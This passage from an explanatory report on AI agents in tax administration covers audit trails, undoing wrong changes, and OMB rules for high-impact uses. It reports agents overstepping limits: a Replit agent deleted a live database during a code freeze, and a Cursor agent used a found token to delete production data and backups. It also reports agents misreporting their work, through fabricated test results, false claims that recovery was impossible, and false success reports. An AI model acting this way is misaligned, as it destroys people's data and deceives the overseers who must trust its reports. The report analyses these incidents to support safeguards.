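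A hash chain can't show that an entry was true when it was made. If the agent's software records a refund of $1,500 while the database still holds $1,200, the chain will preserve the false entry. Dai and colleagues tested an agent program that chained its own records. In 28 runs whose records were false from the start, the chain passed its check every time.

### What the agent's software leaves out

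An agent's record can mislead even when nobody tampers with it. Dai and colleagues ran five coding-agent programs on small programming tasks, using models from several companies. They separately logged what passed between each program and its model, then compared that log with the record the program saved. They found that 33 of 395 unaltered records, about 8%, would mislead a reader. The study's main text gives a total of 365 because it leaves out 30 runs with a smaller model, which produced no misleading records.

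The rate of misleading records varied widely between products. SWE-agent produced 31 of the 33, about a third of its 90 records. The other four programs produced two in 305 records.

SWE-agent accepts only one tool call per reply. If the model sends more than one, the program rejects the reply and prompts the model for a single call, but it saves neither the reply nor the rejection. Every line in the record is true, but a reader cannot tell that anything is missing. In the runs with GPT-5.5, 37 of the model's 412 tool calls were missing from the record.

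Nearly all of those 37 were calls that SWE-agent had rejected without running. The gaps therefore mostly hid attempted actions, which is less serious than hiding changes. The tasks were coding tasks with a seven-minute limit, so an office can't assume that 8% of its own records would be misleading, but it can run the same comparison on the product it plans to buy.

The study also examined 16 agent frameworks, which are software kits for building agents, and found that none keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. Thirteen keep nothing like this. The other three have an append-only log, where a program can add entries but not change existing ones, but the agent's own software writes it. The study used a language model to examine the frameworks, and a second model from another company also found that none passed.

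Reading the records more carefully helps only a little. Dai and colleagues gave AI models and people records that the researchers had altered in one place. The AI model with the fewest false alarms noticed 49% of the alterations, and panels of three people noticed 37%. The AI readers also described much of their evidence as independently supported when it was only the agent's own account.

Comparing the records with the outside log worked far better. Using rules the researchers had fixed in advance, a program detected 64 of 66 altered records and raised no false alarms on 84 clean ones.

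### Taking the record from the database

For a change to a tax account, the best outside source is the database that holds the account. It can write the audit entry in the same transaction as the change, so it commits both or neither. The entry then exists even if the agent's software crashes immediately afterward. The database can also record changes made by other routes, such as an administrator typing a correction directly.

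But the database records only a login and some values, not which letter the agent read, which model was running or what the employee saw before she clicked. The office needs the agent's record for those facts, and it can match the two records by request number, as in the daily reconciliation described earlier.

The agent must not be able to write to the part of the audit trail that the database keeps. Dai and colleagues gave the agent's software and the outside log separate logins, and blocked every network connection except the one that passed through the logging program. The model's supplier, which they did not control, also keeps a copy of each call, and all 708 copies matched the log exactly. A tax office could ask its supplier for the same copies, but these would show only what the model received and requested, which may differ from what the ledger holds.

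### One entry for every decision

Sterling (2026), in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, describes a design in which no change can happen without a record. It works as follows:

1. Each agent sees only the data it needs for its task. It can't change anything directly, so it proposes a change.
2. A central program, which sees all the data, checks the proposal against a fixed list of rules.
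3. If the proposal satisfies every rule, the program makes the change and logs the approval.
4. If it breaks a rule, the program leaves the data alone, and logs the refusal and the reason.

Each decision adds exactly one entry, nothing else adds any, and nobody can change an entry afterwards.

The central check matters because two agents can make proposals that are reasonable separately but wrong in combination. In Sterling's example, two agents share a budget of $100,000. One wants to spend $45,000 and the other $60,000, and each can see that there is enough money. In a tax office, one agent might refund a $1,500 credit while another puts it towards next year's tax. If the rule is that nobody can use more credit than the account holds, the central program would approve whichever proposal arrived first and refuse the other.

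An expert first writes a structured description of the field, including its policies and the conditions for each step. A language model can then turn that description into rules and code. Sterling suggests that a person then follow a case through every stage and add a rule wherever a forbidden change would still be possible. For a tax ledger, an official should also approve the final wording of each rule, because the program will strictly enforce even a bad rule.

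Sterling proves mathematically that the design keeps to its rules and logs every decision, but warns that real software has bugs. The proof also assumes that outside facts enter the system correctly. If a scanner misreads $6,500 as $8,500, the refund can satisfy every rule and the audit entry will show no sign of the error. Sterling built working versions for medical billing and for disclosing security flaws, but neither resembles a tax ledger that runs on 60-year-old code.

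### Who watches the administrators

Any audit trail depends on the people who run the system. A privileged account lets its holder do things an ordinary user can't, such as change settings or install software. Depending on the system, the holder may also be able to switch off the logging, so these are the accounts an office has most reason to monitor.

IRS policy requires a central system to manage and monitor all privileged accounts. The system logs what administrators do and can record their sessions. TIGTA's *The IRS Needs to Address Access Control Deficiencies* (2026), published in May, found that none of the 14 approved privileged accounts on the agency's Enterprise Data Platform was in that system. The cloud platform combines data from across the agency, including more than 360 million individual taxpayer records.

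This happened because the platform runs in a cloud belonging to the Treasury, which has a separate user directory that the IRS monitoring system can't manage. The platform team had formally listed the problem in January 2024. IRS staff told the auditors that a Treasury security centre monitored the accounts, but the IRS couldn't produce evidence of it. The auditors also found that somebody had logged in with a privileged account that had been left unapproved by a mistake in the manual approval process.

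The missing evidence doesn't prove that there was no monitoring, and TIGTA did not report that any administrator had misused an account. The IRS added a monitoring dashboard in October 2025 and agreed to all four audit recommendations. The platform mainly supplies data for analysis and customer service, so the finding is not about the ledger itself.

It is still a warning for anyone planning to connect an agent, because the monitoring system also can't manage service accounts, the logins that programs use, outside the IRS network. If an agent had elevated access to that cloud, the system would be unable to manage its account.

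Other audits have found related weaknesses. TIGTA reported in August 2026 that audit data from the cloud system that tracks IRS laptops and phones had never reached the agency's central store of audit trails. MeriTalk reports that the staff who run the store didn't know the system existed, although the IRS had moved to it in November 2024. GAO's *IRS Financial Reporting* (2026) lists three new weaknesses in access controls and 17 open recommendations on information systems. GAO said such weaknesses raise the risk of unauthorised changes to data, though the IRS had other checks to catch errors in its financial statements.

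### The Post Office Horizon case

For well over a decade, Britain's Post Office trusted its computer records over the subpostmasters who ran local branches under contract. The case involved no AI. Subpostmasters had to use an accounting system called Horizon, which the Post Office introduced in 2000 and the technology company Fujitsu operated. Every four or five weeks, Horizon calculated how much cash and stock a branch should have. When a branch had less, the Post Office held the subpostmaster responsible and blamed the shortfall on carelessness or crime.

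About 1,000 people were prosecuted and convicted, according to the first volume of the public inquiry's report, published in 2025. City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system* reports that about 236 people went to prison. The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers* reports that the inquiry's chairman, Sir Wyn Williams, saw "a real possibility" that Horizon had contributed to 13 suicides.

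A group of 555 subpostmasters took the Post Office to the High Court. *Judgment (No.6) “Horizon Issues”* (Fraser, 2019) concluded that the version of Horizon in use until 2010 was not robust, and that its successor did not deserve the confidence the Post Office had placed in it. The judge accepted that the latest version was far better.

The trial also revealed that the records could misattribute transactions. Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu employee, testified that Fujitsu staff could insert transactions into a branch's accounts from outside without the subpostmaster's knowledge. The Post Office's expert wrote that he had "established" that Roll was wrong. Fujitsu's witnesses then corrected their statements and accepted that staff could do this. To the subpostmaster, an inserted transaction could look as if somebody had entered it at the branch counter. Fraser found that Fujitsu had tried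 to keep the court from learning of this ability until shortly before the trial, and that the Post Office had made misleading public statements as a result.

If a record doesn't distinguish an outside administrator's entries from the branch's own, it is poor evidence against the branch. An agent that posts entries under an employee's login would create the same problem.

Fujitsu's internal incident reports contained better evidence. In 2006 one employee wrote that a problem "has been around for years" and affected several sites most weeks. Fujitsu staff closed some reports with codes that suggested user error, even though the reports had ruled it out. Staff also debated whether to tell subpostmasters about known bugs. Fujitsu handed over about 5,000 further records of known errors in September 2019, months after the trial ended.

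The Post Office's main defence was that Horizon worked well nearly all the time. Its barrister suggested that a subpostmaster was more likely to be struck by lightning than to lose money through a bug. Fraser rejected the comparison, citing the huge number of incident reports in which bugs could have affected branch accounts.

The defence would have been weak even if Horizon's error rate had been very low. Suppose 10,000 branches balance their accounts 12 times a year, and the software creates a false shortfall once in 1,000 times. That makes 120 false shortfalls a year. If theft causes another 120, half the shortfalls come from the software, even though it is right 99.9% of the time. A prosecutor who looks only at branches with shortfalls therefore can't treat 99.9% as the chance that the subpostmaster is guilty. An agency that defends a disputed entry by quoting its agent's accuracy would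 make the same mistake.

The lottery accounts show how much the Post Office could gain from an automatic link to a second record. Lottery terminals ran on a separate system that originally sent no sales data to Horizon electronically. The Post Office issued corrections worth about £11.3 million in 2010, £4.5 million in 2011 and less than £1 million in 2012, when it introduced an automatic transfer. Much of the fall came before 2012, so the transfer can't explain all of it. But Fraser concluded that the transfer had fixed a defect in Horizon rather than carelessness in the branches.

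Senior managers at the Post Office had opportunities to look into the complaints. On 1 July 2016 the chief executive, Paula Vennells, asked for a report on claims about a £24,000 error in Horizon. A colleague ordered an urgent review but told staff to "stand down" the same day, and the Post Office blacked out the reasons in the documents. That month the board approved a strategy that described the Post Office's IT as not fit for purpose, while its solicitors told the claimants that investigations consistently pointed to human error or dishonesty.

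City AM reports that Williams found Post Office and Fujitsu managers had "maintained a fiction" that Horizon's data was accurate. Redress has taken years. The Justice Gap's *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from ‘re-traumatising’ redress system* (2026) reports that the Ministry of Justice has quashed 611 convictions under a 2024 Act. Compensation had reached about £1.44 billion by the end of January 2026, but 1,528 people were still waiting for an offer.

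When a taxpayer disputes a figure that an agent entered, the tax office should give them the audit entry and the documents behind it, and disclose any known faults in that version of the agent. It should also be able to support the figure with evidence from outside the ledger, such as the employer's wage statement.

### Cost and privacy

The basic trail takes little storage space. If each entry takes two kilobytes, an agent that makes 3,000 changes a day produces about 1.5 gigabytes in 250 working days. If the office also copies ten scanned pages for each change, at 100 kilobytes a page, it needs about 750 gigabytes. The outside log in the *Hearsay* study needed to be 1.08 times as large as the records it checked, but it took up 2.78 times as much space because two of the agent programs rewrote their whole file at every step and the researchers kept each version.

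Retrieving audit data can cost more than storing it. Fujitsu charged for retrieving Horizon's audit data, and one question in the litigation was whether the charges had discouraged the Post Office from requesting it. A contract for an AI agent should let the agency retrieve the agent's entire audit trail without a fee for each request.

An audit trail can also harm the people it is meant to protect. It collects incomes, addresses and bank details in one place, often for years, and anyone who can read it could leak them. Sterling's design does not guarantee that the log stays confidential. An append-only trail also makes it harder to comply when the law requires an office to delete someone's data.

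The office can reduce the risk by storing a reference to each document and its fingerprint instead of a copy. This works well for a scanned letter but poorly for a short number. There are fewer than a billion possible Social Security numbers, so a thief who had the fingerprints could hash every possible number and look for matches. Adding a long random value to each number before hashing prevents this, if the office stores the random values elsewhere. If the office later has to delete the data, it can destroy the random value so that nobody can match the fingerprint to a person.

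### What a trail can't prevent

An audit trail prevents nothing by itself. The database will log a wrong refund just as it logs a correct one, and the money will go out the same day. To stop a wrong refund, the office needs both software that acts on the entry, for example by holding any refund for two days if an agent has just changed the bank account, and an employee with time to review the held refund.

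People outside the office may also need to know what the trail contains. Australia learned only after a delay that an OpenAI agent had gained access to a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Even a complete log of that access could not help the authorities protect the portal until somebody told them about it.

An office can test its audit trail before it has to rely on it. Each month, an employee who had no part in the work could pick 20 of the agent's changes at random and try to reconstruct them from the trail alone, including the old value, the document behind the change and the person who approved it. She should then compare her results with the ledger and the original documents. If she can't reconstruct every change, the office should not give the agent more authority until it fixes the trail.

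## What can be undone after a wrong change

An audit trail can show that a taxpayer's refund was $1,200 before an agent changed it. What has happened since then determines whether the office can still give her the $1,200 and whether that would repair the harm. Programmers, managers and suppliers may mean different things when they say a change "can be undone".

### Four kinds of undoing

| Operation | What happens | What it leaves behind |
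|---|---|---|
| Cancelling a transaction | The database drops a group of changes before it commits them | Nothing in the ledger |
| Restoring a backup | Staff replace the database with an earlier copy | The old state, without anything entered since |
| Posting a compensating transaction | A new entry offsets the wrong one | Both entries, side by side |
| Making the person whole | The organisation puts her back where she would have stood | Whatever money, time and rights it can't return |

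Cancelling a transaction and restoring a backup are both forms of rollback, which returns data to an earlier state. A compensating transaction instead corrects the balance by adding an entry that offsets a committed one. Tax agencies and banks use compensating transactions because erasing entries would destroy the account's history.

All three operations change only data. Fully repairing the harm to someone may also require a payment, a letter to their mortgage lender or a decision to hear a late appeal.

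### One refund at five stages

Suppose a taxpayer owes $5,000 in tax and her employer has withheld $6,200, so she is due a refund of $1,200. Her brother works for the same firm. An agent misreads a letter from the firm and moves $1,000 of her withheld tax to her brother's account, which reduces her refund to $200.

A wrong change can be undone completely and with almost no effort only before it is committed. The database treats the two changes, one on each account, as a single transaction. If a rule rejects either change, the database cancels both, and the accounts stay as they were.

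After the change is committed, the agency posts two more entries, which take $1,000 off the brother's account and put it back on hers. If the $200 has already gone out, the agency sends a second refund of $1,000. The balances are right again, but any program that read either one while it was wrong may have kept the wrong figure.

Once the agency has sent a taxpayer a notice wrongly saying that $1,000 of the withheld tax wasn't hers, it can send a correction, but it can't give back the afternoon she spent on the phone or the fee she paid an adviser. If she planned to pay her rent with the refund, she may also owe her landlord a late charge.

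**After the money has paid another debt.** Her brother is behind on child support, a debt that the US government can collect from a tax refund. His account now shows $1,000 in his favour, so the money goes to the child-support office and then to his children's mother, who spends it. The agency can still pay the sister out of its own funds. But if it reverses the entry on the brother's account, he owes $1,000 that he never received himself, and the agency has to collect it from someone who was already behind on his payments.

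Correcting a ledger entry doesn't restore a right of appeal that has expired. If someone had 60 days to object to a notice and missed the deadline because she was in hospital for most of them, only the law, or an official with the power to reopen the case, can restore that right. The rules vary by country and type of decision. The software may also block the correction if the database rejects entries for a closed tax year.

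The agent made the same $1,000 mistake in all five cases. The cases differed in how long the mistake went uncorrected and how many people had acted on it.

### What a restored backup erases

Restoring a backup is a poor remedy for a few wrong entries. Suppose an office copies its database at midnight, its agent posts 3,000 adjustments during the day, and at 5 p.m. somebody notices that 30 of them are wrong. Restoring the midnight copy would remove those 30, along with the 2,970 correct adjustments and every payment, return and change of address that staff and other programs had entered since midnight.

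Restoring the database to its state at midnight doesn't undo what has happened outside it since. If the agency sent out 500 refunds that afternoon, the restored ledger has no record of them, and the next payment run may send them again. The agency can avoid this by replaying the day's transaction log without the wrong entries, but this becomes difficult once later entries depend on the wrong ones. For example, a penalty calculated from a wrong balance will be wrong even if it was posted correctly.

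It is safer to load the backup on a separate machine, look up what the 30 accounts contained, and post 30 compensating transactions in the live ledger. An office whose audit trail keeps the old values doesn't need the backup for this. Backups are most useful when the whole database is lost.

### Following the error into other records

An offsetting entry corrects only one line. In the refund example, the wrong line also led to a notice, a payment to the child-support office, a note in each sibling's file and perhaps a copy at the state tax agency. Each of these has to be corrected separately, and the office correcting the error first has to know about them.

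Agents make this harder because they store conclusions as well as facts. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on agents that carry information from one task to the next. It finds that when a system replaces a stored fact, it rarely re-examines the summaries and later commitments that relied on the old one. A case summary could therefore still list $1,000 as the brother's after an employee had corrected both ledgers.

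One design in their survey deals with this by withdrawing everything derived from a bad record as soon as somebody marks that record invalid, then republishing each item only after checking it. Without the withdrawal, other agents would keep using the wrong items while staff work through the list. The design needs a map of which record came from which, and that map is incomplete wherever a summary has dropped its sources. In a tax office, the "data read" field of the audit trail can serve as the map, at least for entries inside the office's own systems.

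Database engineers use a pattern called a saga for tasks that run through several systems. They prepare a compensating step for each step of the task, and if the task fails, the software runs the compensating steps, usually starting with the one for the latest step. In the example, the software would stop the child-support payment before moving the $1,000 back. Ding and colleagues point out that this works only if somebody has written the compensating steps and the original state can still be worked out. It fails when a step has had an outside effect that nobody can reverse.

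Recovery can also cause damage. An agent that resumes from a saved checkpoint may generate its last request again, and the bank or payment system will treat it as a new one. A common protection is to give each payment a permanent request number, so that the payment system ignores any request whose number it has already handled.

### "It is reversible, so it is low risk"

An office that wants to let its agent write alone has an attractive argument. The agency can reverse anything the agent posts, so a mistake is an inconvenience and the risk is low. The argument depends on four premises:

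- Somebody finds the error.
- The office can trace its effects.
- The effects are still inside systems that the office controls.
- Reversing them costs little.

Even a change that would be easy to reverse is permanent in practice if nobody knows it is wrong. Errors are not always found, as HMRC's years of small overcharges show.

Tracing what relied on a change depends on record-keeping, so an office can test how well it does this. It can pick a completed change and try to list everything that used the changed figure. The list will usually be least complete for copies held by other organisations, because the office can't see what they did with the figure.

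The effects of a wrong change can quickly move beyond the office's control. Citibank discovered its mistaken payment to Revlon's lenders the next morning, but they had already received almost $900 million. Tax agencies have stronger powers than banks to recover money, but using them against someone who has spent a refund in good faith is slow and may cause more hardship than the original error.

The staff time needed to correct wrong entries depends mostly on how soon they are corrected. If an employee can post an offsetting entry in ten minutes on the same evening, correcting 30 entries takes five hours. Two months later, each correction might take three hours because it involves a letter, a telephone call, a second payment and another agency. The same 30 errors would then take 90 hours, a seven-hour day for about 13 employees. This excludes taxpayers' time, which isn't in the agency's budget.

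If each premise held in 90% of cases, and they were independent, all four would hold in only about 66%:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66

In reality the four conditions are linked, since an error found late has usually spread further, left the system and become expensive. All four may therefore hold more often than 66% of the time, but when one fails, others will tend to fail with it, and those are the cases that seriously harm people.

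The argument is sound for some changes. If an agent puts a letter in the wrong internal queue, and a program checks the queues every evening, all four premises hold, so there is little reason to make an employee approve each move. But reversibility can vary within a type of change, because a change that is easy to reverse within hours may be impossible to reverse months later. An assessor should therefore judge reversibility as of the time the office would probably discover the error.

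Even people who work closely with a system can misjudge what they can recover. In two incidents with coding agents, which write and run software for developers, the first statements about recovery were false or too pessimistic.

### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was trying out a Replit agent that builds applications from plain-language instructions. The agent deleted his live database even though he had declared a "code and action freeze", during which nothing was supposed to change. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune. *Incident 1152* in the AI Incident Database, a public register, is dated 18 July 2025 and adds that the agent reportedly fabricated test results and other data.

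When Lemkin asked whether he could get the data back, the agent told him that a rollback would not work. He tried one himself and recovered the data. He suspected that the agent had either made up its answer or not known what recovery options existed. No published evidence shows which explanation is correct.

The extent of the damage is also unclear. The register's entry still refers to "significant data loss", while Fortune reports that Lemkin recovered the data. Both accounts rely heavily on his posts at the time. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion itself and called it unacceptable.

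Masad said that the company had begun separating development databases from live ones automatically, was improving its rollback tools, and was working on a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. The separation is the most important of these changes because it doesn't depend on the agent obeying, as the freeze evidently did. Lemkin told Fortune that, in hindsight, he would have challenged the agent's account of the deletion instead of relying on it.

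### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes booking-management software for car-rental firms. On 24 April 2026, the date on the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page, an AI agent deleted the company's live database and the backups stored with it. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The deletion took nine seconds, according to the company's founder, Jeremy Crane, quoted in Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

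The agent was working on a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system meant for testing, when it ran into a login problem. It found a token, a string that works as a password for programs, on the developer's machine. It used the token to send a single delete command to Railway, the company that hosted the database. Crane wrote, in a post copied on Readwise, that PocketOS had created the token for routine work on web addresses and did not know it could delete stored data.

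The most recent backup PocketOS could reach was three months old. Its customers had to rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours later, Railway still couldn't confirm whether it could recover anything, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. Crane announced on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the restoration as apparently complete.

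Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab), agrees with Crane on the command and the token but not on the backups. Crane said the command had wiped them. Abdelwahab writes that it had only made them "look unavailable" in the dashboard, and that Railway also keeps separate disaster backups at another site. He doesn't specify which copy Railway used. The distinction made little difference to PocketOS over those two days, because it had customers at the counter and nobody could find the backups.

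People also disagree about who was to blame. Crane blamed Railway more than the agent, because Railway's interface carried out destructive commands without asking for confirmation. Abdelwahab replied that the interface behaved as expected for an authenticated program, but conceded that Railway hadn't made it obvious how much access each kind of token gives. The token in this case gave access to everything in the account, though Railway also offers tokens limited to one project. Other developers blamed PocketOS for letting an agent work where it could reach live data.

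Some summaries of the incident are out of date. An AI-generated entry on OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* still lists "significant data loss", but Abdelwahab writes that PocketOS has all its data. The well-supported harms are an outage of about 30 hours, two days of working from old records, and a great deal of emergency work by the car-rental firms, none of which had chosen to use an agent.

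### What an agent's confession is worth

After both incidents, the agents produced apologies. Replit's agent described "a catastrophic failure on my part" and said that it had panicked. When Crane asked Cursor why it had deleted the database, its reply included the sentence "I guessed instead of verifying" and a list of the rules it had broken.

These statements are poor evidence of what caused the deletions. A language model given a record of a disaster and asked for its reasons will generate a plausible answer, whether or not that answer describes what produced the command. Crane's question also assumed that the agent had done something wrong. The Replit agent's confession is further in doubt because the agent also wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't recover his data.

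Parts of a confession may still be true, and some can be checked. Cursor wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. An investigator could compare that claim with the transcript from before the command, and use Railway's records to establish what the command was and which token was sent with it. Those records are also more useful than the confession for preventing a repeat, because they identify a problem PocketOS can fix by replacing a token that had too much access.

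### How little research covers recovery

Little of the research on agents that keep information between tasks deals with undoing errors. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues classified in their survey, 269 deal with retrieving stored information and only 27, about 6%, offer any rollback. None of the 27 appeared before 2025. The survey found no work that reports how often recovery succeeds after data goes wrong, or what it costs, though it describes a few recent attempts to define such measures.

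The figure of 27 is an estimate. When two people independently labelled a sample, they agreed on only 11 of the 19 works that either of them marked as offering rollback. The figure also combines three abilities: restoring an agent's own stored facts, unwinding a half-finished task, and undoing an outside effect such as a payment. The last, which a tax office needs most, is rarer than the total suggests.

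Ding and colleagues searched specifically for work on rollback and found little, so careless counting probably doesn't explain a gap this large. Their survey covers research on agents, not the underlying databases, which have had reliable ways to cancel a transaction for decades. An office can't assume that an agent product will add recovery tools to those the ledger already has.

The same gap exists in finance. The survey describes tests that score trading agents on their returns and banking agents on whether they follow hundreds of rules. It found none that checks whether an agent can reverse a wrong trade or revoke a wrongly granted login.

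### Correcting the agent's history but not the record

An office that discovers a mistake may have to correct both the ledger and the history that the agent reads before its next step. Developers often clean up these histories to save space or to hand a task to another agent, and they may be tempted to remove the mistake so that it doesn't confuse the next agent.

Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, tested what happens if only an agent's history is cleaned. They work at Salesforce, which also supplies the IRS's agents. In their main experiment, an agent fills in a grid, such as a weekly plan of meals and venues, by looking up the right value for each square. The researchers stopped 319 runs after the agent had entered a wrong value and left that value in the grid. They then had another model, either GPT-5.5 or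 Claude Sonnet 5, continue from that point with one of four versions of the history.

With the original history, which included the first agent's mistake, the second model got 50% of the next few unfinished squares right. With an added note that contained no information, it got 51%, and with a note that correctly identified the mistake and gave the correct value, it got 66%. When an edited history showed the first agent entering the correct value instead, the second model got 44%, which was worse than when the mistake was left in.

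A second experiment used AppWorld, the simulated apps in which Advani had counted false reports of success. The researchers stopped each run just after the agent changed a database. They then independently varied whether the database contained the change and whether the reply in the agent's history reported success or failure. The table gives the share of tasks that the next model completed.

| | Reply reports success | Reply reports failure |
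|---|---|---|
| Change is missing from the database | 28% | 45% |
| Change is in the database | 49% | 38% |

The next model did better when the reply was true. In tasks where the change had added a new row, Claude Sonnet 5 added the row again in 51% of runs after a false failure message, compared with 4% after a true success message. In a payment system, the duplicate row could be a second refund.

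Restoring a backup can create two mismatches. If an office restores last night's ledger but leaves the agent's case notes unchanged, the notes will describe adjustments that are no longer in the ledger. If refunds have gone out but the restored ledger has no record of them, an agent that relies on the ledger may send them again.

The experiments have limits. The truthful note and the cleaned history differed in source as well as truth, since the note came from outside and the history appeared as the agent's own action. The success and failure messages also differed in wording and detail. The researchers chose where to stop the runs, and most of the note's benefit was on the one square it named. When they repeated the AppWorld test with six more models, the pattern was clear in six of the eight models tested overall. None of the tasks involved a tax account, so the percentages won't carry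 over.

The direction of the result still fits bookkeeping practice. A compensating transaction leaves the wrong entry visible and adds a correct one with a reason, much like the truthful note. An office could do the same for its agents by first correcting the ledger, then adding a dated note to the case file with the error, the correct value and the entry that corrected it.

### Holding periods

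A holding period is a delay between a change and its effects, during which the office can still cancel the change. Railway already gave customers 48 hours to reverse a deletion of stored data made in its dashboard, but deletions made through its API took effect immediately, and the agent used the API. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both. A tax office should likewise build the delay into the system that pays refunds, so that it covers every screen, program and agent that can request a refund.

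A hold on payments prevents a wrong refund only if a check finds the error before the hold ends. Otherwise, the refund just goes out late. If a program reconciles the day's work every night, a one-day hold gives the office time to stop any wrong payments the program finds. But it doesn't help with a mistake that only the taxpayer could recognise, because she won't have heard about the change yet.

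Holding every change would be unfair to the people whose 2,970 adjustments were correct, some of whom need the money. An office can hold only the changes that are hard to reverse, or only the disputed part of an amount. In the refund example, it could pay the undisputed $200 at once, keep the other $1,000 unassigned, and ask the sister whose it is. HMRC takes a similar approach in the second rollout of its Child Benefit checks, and now writes to families before it stops their payments.

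### Staged release

Staged release means letting a change take effect in steps, with a chance to stop between them. Railway's dashboard collects a customer's changes in a list, shows the difference they would make, and applies nothing until the customer confirms. For an agent that corrects tax accounts, the steps could run from the easiest to reverse to the hardest:

1. The agent's change goes into a waiting table, where no other system can read it.
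2. A program compares it with the approved request, and the database commits it to the ledger.
3. A read-back check confirms the entry, and only then does the agency send the notice.
4. The agency waits for the taxpayer's reply or for the deadline in the notice.
5. It pays the money out or uses it for another debt.

The order of the steps matters more than their number. An agency that pays the child-support office on the same day it sends the notice takes the step that is hardest to reverse before the taxpayer can object. The fourth step can be short if an agent has increased a refund, because few people object to a larger refund. It should last as long as the law allows the taxpayer to reply if the agent has reduced the refund.

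The agency can also release changes in small batches, as described earlier for benefit checks. This limits how many people an error reaches, while the steps above limit how far it gets in each case. An office with a new agent has good reason to use both.

### Separate backups

A backup protects against a runaway agent only if the agent can't delete it. Backups should be stored separately from the live database, under a login that neither the agent nor its developers' everyday tokens can access. PocketOS's backups lacked this protection because one command could delete both the data and the copies.

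Engineers set two targets for backups. The recovery point is how much recent data the office can tolerate losing, and the recovery time is how long it can go without the system. PocketOS in effect had a recovery point of three months until Railway stepped in, and a recovery time of two days. A benefit office that copies its database every midnight could lose almost 24 hours of entries, and it could reduce that to minutes by continuously sending its transaction log to a second site.

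The office also needs to keep copies for longer than errors stay hidden. If an agent corrupts a directory of bank accounts for 30 days before staff notice, and the office keeps only two weeks of nightly copies, every copy will contain some of the damage. The office should restore a copy on a spare machine from time to time to find out whether a file is unreadable or a restore takes four days instead of four hours.

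Agencies that rent their systems should have contracts that state which backup copies the supplier keeps, for how long, and how quickly it must restore them. Otherwise, a benefit office may have to ask about backups for the first time while pensioners are waiting for a payment. After the PocketOS recovery, a Railway customer posting as docrocket-mad, in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, asked the company to look for a disaster backup of a database that belonged to a children's science-education business. The customer had learned from Railway's blog post that such copies existed.

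## What the rules require before an agent is deployed

Holding periods, separate backups and full checks all take time or money, so an office in a hurry may leave them out. Governments try to prevent this mainly by requiring an impact assessment before deployment. This is a written study of an AI system's purpose, data, likely harms and safeguards. Managers can mistake two other documents for an impact assessment.

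| Document | When an office needs it | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Before deployment, and again after major changes | Whether AI is suitable for this task, whom it could harm and what would limit the harm |
| Security authorisation | Before a computer system goes live | Whether an official accepts the security risk of running the system |
| Audit report | After the system has been in use | Whether the organisation did what it was supposed to do |

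An agent can have a security authorisation and still be unfit for its job. It can post a brother's interest to his sister's account even if its connection to the ledger is encrypted and its login is properly limited. A good impact assessment, in turn, might not reveal that nobody monitors the administrators' logins. TIGTA found this kind of gap on the IRS's cloud data platform. An audit can find both problems, but only after the agent has been working on people's accounts.

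### Which federal uses count as high-impact

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees US federal agencies, set out the main rules for them in a 2025 memorandum, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21). Most of the memo tells agencies to adopt AI faster, but it also sets minimum safeguards for uses that OMB calls high-impact.

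A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on any of these:

- someone's civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programs
- access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
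- strategic assets, including sensitive or classified information

OMB also lists uses of AI that agencies must presume to be high-impact when the AI is a principal basis for the agency's action. The list includes ruling on requests for federal benefits and loans, deciding whether someone still qualifies for a benefit, and detecting attempted fraud against government services. It also includes translation that directly informs an agency's decision, so an agent could fall under the rules just for translating a taxpayer's letter from Spanish for the employee deciding her case.

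Correcting a tax account is not on the list, so the agency has to apply the general definition of high-impact AI. A $300 adjustment is legally binding on the taxpayer, but an official could argue that it doesn't affect her privacy, her access to services or anything else in the definition. That would be a narrow reading, since a wrong debt can lead the agency to withhold a refund or take part of her wages. The IRS already treats some case-selection tools as high-impact, and they affect a taxpayer less directly than an entry in her account does.

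An agency can't avoid the rules just by having a person approve each decision, because a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight. But OMB also notes that AI can be part of a sensitive process without being a principal basis for the outcome. This is hard to judge for the IRS's planned agent for fraud cases. The agent's summary may be only an aid if employees also read the taxpayer's own pages, but it is the basis for the decision if they read only the summary, regardless of the official procedure. The IRS would have to measure how often employees open the original pages to know which is the case.

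An official who concludes that a listed use is not high-impact must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer. The agency must also publish a summary of each such decision.

### The minimum practices

Agencies must follow seven practices for every high-impact use.

| Practice | What the agency must do |
|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | Test under conditions that reflect expected real-world results, and plan how to reduce the risks |
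| Impact assessment | Complete it before deployment and update it periodically |
| Monitoring | Look for harm, and for changes in the system, its data or how staff use it |
| Training | Teach the people who operate the AI to interpret its output and manage its risks |
| Human oversight | Provide oversight that suits the use and, when practicable, a fail-safe against significant harm |
| Remedies | Give affected people timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate |
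| Feedback | Let users and the public comment, where appropriate, and use what they say |

Suppliers often keep their models' inner workings secret. The agency may then test the AI by sending it queries and observing its outputs, or by giving the supplier test data and obtaining the results. For an agent, the result depends on which outputs the testers check. Testers who read only the closing messages would record a pass every time the agent wrongly reported success. They need to let the agent change a copy of the ledger, so that they can compare the entries with what they requested.

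The impact assessment must cover:

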